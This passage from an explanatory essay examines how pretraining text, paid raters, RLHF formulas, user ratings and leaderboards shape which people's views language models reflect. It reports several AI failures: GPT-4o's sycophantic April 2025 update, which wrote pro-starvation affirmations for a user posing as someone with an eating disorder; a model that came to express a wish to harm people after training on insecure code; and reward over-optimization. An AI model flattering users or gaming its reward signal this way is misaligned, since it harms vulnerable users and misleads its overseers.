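Many news publishers now block AI crawlers. Suppose news sites supply 20 percent of the text a developer could use, and sites with half of that news text block its crawler. News then makes up 10/90, or about 11 percent, of what remains, and every other source's share rises by a ninth. A developer that can afford licences can still get the blocked articles, but one that relies on free crawls will train its models more on text from people and companies that still allow crawlers. Outsiders can't check the final mix for the leading closed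 models because the developers don't publish their training data.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite or refine the pages they keep. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, describes using language models to both score and refine web text. Rewriting may remove some prejudice. In *BhashaKritika* (2025), a measure of religious bias fell from 1.43 in Hindi source documents to 1.14 in the textbook-style text a model produced from them. Rewriting can also remove the writer's voice, since a model that turns a forum post in dialect into a textbook passage will probably drop the dialect even if it keeps the facts.

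### From the writers' share to the model's views

Even if young, liberal, urban people wrote or chose most of the text, the model will not necessarily share their opinions, because most text expresses no political opinion. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the data used to train three open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Only about 5 percent of the documents from *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one.

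Pretraining also teaches a model to continue many kinds of text, including text it would be odd for one person to write. In simplified form, the probability of a continuation $y$ after a text $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid k,x),\qquad p(k\mid x)\propto\alpha_k\,p(x\mid k)$$

where $k$ is a kind of writer and $\alpha_k$ is that kind's share of the training text. Suppose liberals wrote 90 percent of the text on some topic and conservatives 10 percent. If a document's opening is 20 times as likely to come from a conservative, the conservative share of the prediction is

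$$\frac{0.1\times20}{0.1\times20+0.9\times1}\approx0.69$$

The conservatives' small share of the data matters little here because the opening makes it fairly clear who is writing. It matters much more when the context gives no clue. The model may still imitate a small group poorly if its training data contains too little of that group's writing to learn $p(y\mid k,x)$ well.

In later training, called *post-training*, developers teach the model to answer as a particular character, the assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that this mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining. They cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also made it express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. That makes sense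 if the model was inferring what sort of character would write such code.

On this account, the largest group of writers doesn't automatically determine the assistant's opinions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Value Drifts*. They trained the same pretrained models on different sets of example answers, so the people whose writing dominated pretraining were the same in each case. When they trained a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, it rose by only 1 point, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 15 points.

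Ceron and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They compared models' stances on eight policy issues with the stances in their training data and found an average correlation of 0.88. But the pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's stances would probably also match a dataset it had never seen. The post-training data they studied leaned in the same direction, which makes it hard to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Ceron and colleagues also say the correlation doesn't establish cause.

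Evidence also suggests that selection isn't the only mechanism. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about human characters and found that the assistant picked up some of the characters' traits. These included arbitrary habits, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger, which are unlikely to belong to any character from pretraining. Prolific writers might therefore pass on habits that no developer meant to select.

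A model can also move away from its usual assistant persona during a conversation, as Llama 3.3 70B did with a simulated user in emotional distress in an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026). A short opinion survey might not show what such a model would say later in a conversation.

Who wrote the training text is therefore weak evidence of which opinions a model will express, although each group's share of that text still affects which people the model can imitate well. A better test would be to pretrain two models on text that differs only in who wrote it, give both the same post-training, and compare their answers in short and long conversations.

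## Paid raters and the preferences that models learn

Much of post-training consists of asking people which of two answers is better, then adjusting the model to give more answers like the ones they chose, usually through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Ordinary users supply some of this feedback, and paid raters supply much of the rest. Pretraining text comes from millions of writers, but a few dozen or a few thousand raters may provide all the comparisons, so one rater can influence the model far more than one writer can.

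### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a number $r$, its reward, and assumes that a rater picks answer X over answer Y with probability

$$P(X\succ Y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_X-r_Y)}}$$

Equal rewards mean a coin toss. A gap of 2 means that the rater picks X about 88 percent of the time.

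A reward model computes $r$ from the text of the request and the answer. Developers train it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If many raters compare the same two answers and a share $p$ of them choose X, the best-fitting gap is

$$r_X-r_Y=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The developer then trains the chat model to write answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

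$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model's probability for each answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart the two are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty keeps training stable and limits over-optimization of the reward, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains. A reward model is only an estimate, and training concentrates on the answers with the highest estimated rewards, which often include answers it overrates. A reward model that is accurate on average can therefore still lead to a bad result, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns.

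The optimum has a simple form. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer X, 20 percent prefer Y, and everyone picks their favourite 90 percent of the time. X wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of the comparisons, which gives a reward gap of about 1.05. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before, and the penalty weight is 0.1, training makes X the more likely answer by

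$$\left(\frac{0.74}{0.26}\right)^{1/0.1}\approx 35{,}000\text{ to }1$$

If the people who prefer Y are 20 percent of raters but 60 percent of users, users as a whole would choose Y in 58 percent of comparisons, yet the model would almost never produce it.

| Who does the comparing | Comparisons X wins | Odds after training, weight 1 | Odds after training, weight 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The raters (20% prefer Y) | 74% | 2.8 to 1 for X | 35,000 to 1 for X |
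| The users (60% prefer Y) | 42% | 1.4 to 1 for Y | 25 to 1 for Y |

With a weight of 1, the model gives each answer exactly as often as people chose it, while a weight of 0.1 makes it give nearly everyone the majority's answer. Recruiting raters who match the users therefore corrects which answer the model favors, but users who prefer a different answer still rarely get it.

### Who the raters have been

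OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on the work of about 40 contractors. Anthropic's early open dataset, HH (for "helpful and harmless"), came from 115 people, who each made nearly 1,500 comparisons on average. Later academic datasets have drawn on more people. The figures below come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study largely by Meta researchers that produced the Community Alignment dataset.

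| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Links choices to individual raters | no | yes | yes |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited raters through Prolific, a paid-survey website, at £9 an hour. Because Prolific's workforce is mostly European and North American, the team ran 33 national studies to widen the sample, which came to include people born in 75 countries. The sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

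It matters who works on such a platform. Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, asked workers on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk how a moderator should treat pairs of comments that mentioned different social groups. The workers' judgments of what was fair differed significantly by race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity.

Since 2025, AI companies have increasingly hired credentialed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, to judge specialist answers. Pay can reflect raters' qualifications; Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. A doctor is a much better judge of a diagnosis than a random survey-taker. But professionals are also more educated and usually richer than most users, and a medical degree doesn't qualify someone to decide how a chatbot should talk about immigration.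 If the same people rate both kinds of answer, the medical data improve, but the political ratings come from a narrower group of people.

Companies disclose little about who rates their current models. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* that developers of reward models often don't document who gave the feedback. To work out the raters' influence, an outsider would need to know how many there were, where they lived, which languages they worked in and how many comparisons each made.

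The outsider would also need to see the instructions given to raters. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own preferences. Raters who follow a detailed company rulebook may be passing on the company's preferences more than their own. If so, their age or nationality would matter less than it does in PRISM.

### Opinions after feedback training

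Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 15 polls by the Pew Research Center into a test called OpinionQA. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. The team put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability that each model gave to every option. They then scored a model $m$ against a group $g$ as

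$$A(m,g)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_m(q),D_g(q))}{N_q-1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D$ is a distribution over the answers, $N_q$ is the number of options, and $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale that one would have to move the model's answers to match the group's. If everybody in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

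Models trained on human feedback matched liberal, educated and wealthy people relatively better than models that had only been pretrained did. The table compares two of OpenAI's models.

| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (with feedback) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
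| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

After feedback, the best-matched group in this study changed from moderates to liberals, but the match with liberals also got worse. People often cite the study as evidence that feedback moved models towards liberals, which overlooks the second result. text-davinci-003 tended to put almost all its probability on one answer, such as over 99 percent on approval of Joe Biden, and no demographic group is that united. As the worked example shows, strong optimization can turn a lean among raters into near-certainty, and a perfectly representative panel wouldn't prevent that.

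The models differed in more than their feedback, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The direction of the shift also varied by topic, and models that were liberal overall gave conservative answers about religion. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly.

These models are long obsolete, and a finished model mixes the effects of its raters with those of the rest of its training. Testing reward models directly avoids some of this mixing. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models the questions and answer options from OpinionQA and converted the rewards into probabilities. How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. But the order of the groups was similar across all seven, with an average rank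 correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which is not what Santurkar and colleagues' findings would lead one to expect. Yang's result doesn't refute the earlier one, because the models, the method and the stage of training all differ. The method may also explain part of Yang's result, because a reward model that scores all the options about equally yields a flat distribution, which will best match whichever groups are most divided. Still, Yang's result is a good reason not to assume that every system trained on human feedback leans towards educated liberals.

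For a more direct measure, Li and colleagues took pairs of answers that PRISM's participants had rated and checked how often each of nine reward models gave the higher score to the answer the participant had rated higher. For each trait, the table gives the gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

| Trait | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
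| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

Traits with many small groups will show larger gaps by chance, because the gap is measured between the highest and lowest groups. In one model, a 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant, though most of the religious gaps were. Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps by location reflect where companies hire raters. That's plausible, but they couldn't check it because they didn't know who the raters were.

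### What raters agree on, and how firmly

On many tasks the choice of raters probably matters little. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100, factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. The same participants' ratings for whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and were spread across the whole scale. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreeing that facts matter is easier than agreeing on which answer is correct, but raters would recognize a wrong sum or a broken program wherever they live.

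People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68 percent of the time. If someone picks their favourite with probability $p$ on each occasion, the chance of choosing the same side twice is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

This equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. A rater like that still shows a clear preference over many comparisons, but even a perfect reward model could predict only 80 percent of their individual choices. The repeat rate was 59 percent for answers that the raters had called only slightly better, so many of those choices reflected very weak preferences.

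Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the problem is worst on questions of value. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar items more than once. The ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9 percent of such pairs in PRISM and 35.7 percent in PluriHarms. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a differently worded version 0.

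Some of these scores can't reflect any stable opinion. Others may come from people who see two sides of an issue and weigh them differently from day to day. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly good and clearly bad answers are probably stable.

Random mistakes usually don't change which answer wins, because they move the pooled rate towards a half but not past it. They matter more if one group makes more of them. If one group picks X 90 percent of the time and another group of the same size picks Y 70 percent of the time, X wins 60 percent of the comparisons. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model then favours X by 58 to 1, so it rarely gives the answer that the less consistent group prefers, even though the groups are equal in size. In PluriHarms, demographic traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so this may not be a common way for groups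 to lose out.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and that dropping the inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, because filtering for consistency could just select the strictest raters. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100, the top of the scale, will look very consistent because the scores have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

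### Answers that raters never see

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, and a language model usually writes those answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith. If the model writes only secular replies, collecting more comparisons will not reveal that preference.

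To find out how often this happens, the researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in a local language, each with four possible answers. One was a Llama model's ordinary answer. The researchers had edited the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. The main analysis uses the 70 percent of requests for which the values came from two scales that political scientists use to compare countries. One scale runs from traditional to secular, and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

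Preferences varied widely within every country. The answers of 21 language models hardly varied at all. In English, nearly all of them fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which covered only 41 percent of people's scores. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, at least one was traditional in only 15 percent of cases on average. If the four answers were independent, that would mean about 4 percent of all answers:

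$$1-(1-0.04)^4\approx0.15$$

The 41 percent figure is rough. People chose among answers that the researchers had deliberately made distinct, while the models wrote freely and GPT-4o judged the results. The main analysis also excludes every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, even though those people may have been content with what models already write. The lack of variety among the models' answers is harder to dispute.

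It is also easy to remedy. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent. They then fine-tuned models towards particular values, using GPT-4o in place of the raters. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, did little better than chance against the same models before fine-tuning. Those trained on the varied answers from a single model won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. A company that spent its whole budget on recruiting a representative panel and then showed it four near-identical answers would learn very little from it.

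### When RLHF serves the average user

Even with representative raters and varied answers, comparisons reveal which answer people prefer but not always how much they care. Suppose 60 percent of users like X slightly better and the rest badly want Y:

| Value of the answer, from 0 to 1 | Group A (60%) | Group B (40%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 |

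Suppose most people slightly prefer answer X, but a minority prefers answer Y so strongly that Y is better on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models each person's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own values multiplied by a number $\beta$ that sets how reliably they pick what they like more. With $\beta=1$, people with weak preferences often choose the answer they like less, so X wins only 46 percent of comparisons and training favours Y. With $\beta=10$, nearly everyone picks their favourite every time, so X wins 57 percent and the model learns to give the worse answer. Some inconsistency among raters is therefore useful, because it shows whose preferences are weak.

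Gölz and colleagues call the resulting loss *distortion*:

$$\text{distortion}=\frac{\text{best achievable average value}}{\text{average value after training}}$$

In the example with $\beta=10$, it is nearly 0.42/0.24 = 1.75. They proved that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a worst-case distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1}$$

which is about 1.08 for $\beta=1$ and 5 for $\beta=10$. A method called Nash learning achieves this bound. Instead of fitting rewards, it looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in comparisons on average. The guarantee also holds when a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). RLHF fits one reward model to everybody, as if a single typical user had made all the choices, and Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion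 can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

A later paper that shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the first reaches a much more favorable result for RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the model gave before RLHF. If the two come from the same distribution, RLHF with a cap on rewards has a worst-case distortion proportional to $\beta$, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. With a mismatch, the bound grows roughly as $\beta B$, where $B$ limits the size of the log ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the model's output. $B$ is 2.3 for a tenfold difference and 6.9 for a thousandfold difference. The loss is therefore moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, according to the paper's plain-language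 summary.

This result is a real defence of RLHF against the claim that disagreement among users breaks it. It also gives developers a reason to collect comparisons on their own model's answers, since an old dataset such as PRISM contains answers from 21 other models. But the bound applies to the average user, so a model can meet it while serving a minority badly. The theory also assumes that raters are a random sample of users. The first worked example does not meet this assumption, because 20 percent of raters represented 60 percent of users.

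### Training for more than one group

The simplest remedy is to change the weight given to each group's judgments. Lerner and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each demographic group's judgments and gave the classifiers equal votes. For people at the intersections of groups, this combination worked better than a single classifier trained on all the judgments. In the first worked example, equal weights would mean that X wins exactly half the comparisons and the reward gap is zero. A developer who knew that 60 percent of users preferred Y could use weights of 60 and 40 percent instead.

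Another approach, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a reward model for each group and then maximizes the reward of whichever group gets the least:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

If the two groups in the first example feel equally strongly, the model gives X half the time and Y half the time, whatever the size of the groups, so everyone gets the wrong answer half the time. The method also has to compare rewards between groups. Raters' choices alone don't provide enough information to do this, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its choices unchanged.

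MaxMin-RLHF also needs enough data on the group it is meant to protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) tested it with a majority that wanted film reviews to be positive and a minority that wanted them short. The minority did roughly as well as the majority only when it supplied about 20 percent of the data. Errors in a reward model shrink roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so if a group supplies 200 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model will have an error about seven times as large as the majority's. The paper's own method learns a common set of features from everyone and only the weights on those features from each group, which raised win rates by up to 20 percent. This helps to the extent that the groups care about the same things in different proportions, so a group that cares about something nobody else does gains less.

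Giving different people different answers avoids the compromise. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single model that takes a user's groups as an input. Groups can overlap, so someone can count as both old and Brazilian, and the developer doesn't need a separate model for every combination. The method extends the Nash learning guarantee to each group separately. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93 percent of the value of its best single option (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with about 78 percent (1.28) under ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee is much simpler than answering an open question, and the method still needs more data as the smallest group gets smaller.

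The system also needs data on which groups a user belongs to, both in training and in use. A chatbot with accounts and memory may have that data, but users may not want it to infer their religion and tailor its answers accordingly. British benefit claimants left questions about similar personal details blank on an optional form.

Country is easier to observe. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models built from PRISM's comparisons for seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel. A general reward model predicted people's choices correctly 58.6 percent of the time on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on each country's data raised this to 62.1 percent, and the paper's best method reached 63.4 percent, so most of the gain came from having national data rather than from the method.

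The method keeps mainly the comparisons on which a country's participants disagreed with the general model, then gives less weight to the strongest disagreements to avoid overfitting to extreme or careless choices. Without that second step, accuracy fell to 46.9 percent, worse than guessing. But some strong disagreements may reflect a country's distinctive preferences, and the method can't distinguish these from mistakes. The Chilean and Mexican data also come from English speakers on Prolific who talked to chatbots in English. A reward model that predicts their choices well could still poorly predict what most people in Chile or Mexico want from a conversation in Spanish.

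Community Alignment partly fills this gap, with comparisons in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used it to train one model for each of its five countries. As context in training, they included another model's explanations of how personality, culture and moral values might have led a person with a given background to make each choice. Averaged over tests of personality, culture, values and morality, the models matched national survey answers 8.59 percent better, in relative terms, than the best alternative. CultureLLM, a model trained directly on survey answers, did worse than an ordinary Llama model in the United States and India. The explanations could teach stereotypes along with preferences, because they are a model's guesses about what people of a certain age, ethnicity and education are like.

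Training a separate model for each country would also leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Zhang and colleagues found that people in all five countries spanned the full range of both value scales, so a model trained for India would still average over Indians who want different answers.

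## Users' ratings and chats as training signals

Besides paying raters, developers collect judgements from their own users for free. Millions of people with real questions can rate ChatGPT's replies using thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. But users decide how often to rate, so those who rate most often get the most weight.

### Why weight follows activity

A developer can train a reward model to predict which replies will get a thumbs-up. It can also use ratings in an *A/B test*, giving a new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. On public comparison sites, visitors vote between two models' answers, and developers can use both the rankings and the votes. Chat logs supply realistic requests for training and testing.

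In all of these, a group's share depends on its size and on how much each member contributes. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of users and each member supplies $m_g$ ratings a month, its share of the ratings is

$$s_g=\frac{p_g\,m_g}{\sum_j p_j\,m_j}$$

Suppose a tenth of users rate 20 answers a month and the rest rate one. The active tenth then supplies

$$\frac{0.1\times20}{0.1\times20+0.9\times1}=\frac{2}{2.9}\approx 69\text{ percent}$$

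of the ratings. If 70 percent of the active users' ratings favour short answers, but only 40 percent of everyone else's do, short answers win 61 percent of the pooled ratings. Counting each user equally would bring that down to 43 percent and reverse the result. This correction is easy for a company that knows which account each rating came from, but it gives no weight to users who never rate anything.

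Chat logs overrepresent established users. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. A random sample of messages will therefore include about 1.5 times as many from the average established user as from the average newcomer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how user feedback contributed.

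OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

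A weighted sum shows how an extra signal can do this:

$$R=(1-w)\,r_{\text{main}}+w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Suppose a candid reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.6 lower on the thumbs signal. The flattering reply gets the higher total once the thumbs signal's weight, $w$, exceeds 0.25. These numbers are invented. OpenAI published no weights and called its explanation an early assessment.

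Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the few users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged it. The company gave more weight to the users' positive reactions than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

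The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. Similarly, the hospital model that predicted cost looked accurate because its testers also judged it by cost. A larger or more representative group of users might have liked the flattery just as much. Optimizing the model on users' ratings didn't mean OpenAI had optimized it for their welfare.

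The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained publicly. In one case described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

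Users' complaints helped catch a problem that their ratings had helped cause. A thumbs-up covers a single reply, and a person may enjoy being praised once. In a complaint, users can describe a pattern over several days or object to a reply that someone else received.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the later account, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early.

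The new sycophancy tests address the failure most directly, because they don't depend on whether users enjoyed the answer. Volunteers in early trials could give more detailed comments, but they would probably be keen users. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a single thumbs-up, though a company can ask about it only with users who stay.

### Votes on public comparison sites

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as an academic project and became the best-known public ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, scaled so that a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64 percent of the time.

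Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of two million comparisons. Several of them disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Their most serious complaint was that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

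Some of the advantage from testing many versions is luck. If 27 identical versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points above the true value on average. Arena replied that fresh votes after release remove this error. It put the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which raises an even chance of winning to less than 52 percent. It also said that private testing was open to every developer, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena said it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

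This answers the complaint about luck fairly well, but fresh votes don't remove the effect of choosing a version that voters really prefer. Arena considers that a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. It is a benefit only if voters' preferences are a good guide to what other people need, and the GPT-4o update gives some reason to doubt that they are. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, objected that Arena's first response didn't address developers picking their best private score, and that the unpublished scores would have been useful to everyone else.

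Llama 4 also shows that the model on a leaderboard can differ from the one released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version separately.

Singh and colleagues also objected to how the data was distributed. They estimated that Google's models had received 19.2 percent of it and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7 percent. Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9 percent of its comparisons, not the 8.8 percent it attributed to the paper. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The paper's low figure, 8.9 percent in the published text, covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models gives 38.6 percent, close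 to Arena's number. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This also gives those models' developers more data.

The usefulness of the data is less certain. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena pointed out that this test has only 500 items and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore can't show how much a model's public ranking would improve, but it does suggest that training on Arena's data helps with the kind of request people make there.

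Anyone can vote on these leaderboards, and good data on voters' age, country or occupation are hard to find. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are "to typical users on typical queries" rather than performance on long, consequential tasks. The voters may not be typical users, however, because people who visit a website to compare chatbots are probably more interested in AI than most. A short visit also gives them little chance to judge the quality of advice given over a week.

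### Who uses ChatGPT and Claude

Much more is known about the chatbots' users, mainly from the companies. By July 2025, about 10 percent of the world's adults used ChatGPT, and people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages from adults, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) later reported more than a billion users and a rising share of messages from people over 35 in nearly every country. People under 35 still sent the largest share in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

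The gender gap among ChatGPT users closed quickly. In early 2023, roughly 80 percent of weekly users had typically male names. By July 2025, 52 percent of users whose names could be classified had typically female names, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English.

Income still matters a great deal. In September 2025, Anthropic reported the ratio of each country's share of Claude use to its share of the working-age population. The ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Anthropic found that 1 percent higher GDP per person went with 0.7 percent more use. If that relationship holds across the whole range, a country with ten times the GDP per person would use Claude about five times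 as much.

The two companies' figures differ on whether poorer countries are catching up. ChatGPT use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries with lower human development. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the 20 countries with the heaviest Claude use per person accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45 percent. The gap between two countries can also widen even when use grows faster, in relative terms, in the one that is behind. If use rises from 1 to 4 percent of adults in one country and from 20 to 40 percent in another, the first has grown faster, but the gap has widened from 19 to 36 percentage points.

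People also use the two products for different things. About three-quarters of ChatGPT conversations in the 2025 study were requests for practical guidance, information or writing, and only about 30 percent of use was for work. On Claude's main website, tasks from computing and mathematical jobs made up 35 percent of conversations in February 2026. In a later survey, about 30 percent of respondents had such jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and few were drivers, cooks or builders. The survey left out infrequent users (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the contrast comes from what the companies count, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the coding product Codex and so probably understates technical work.

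These studies count users and messages, not ratings. A group could send half of the messages but rarely press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and so have little influence on a reward signal based on those ratings. Researchers could work out whose ratings shape a model only if the companies also published how often each group rates answers.

### When badly served users leave

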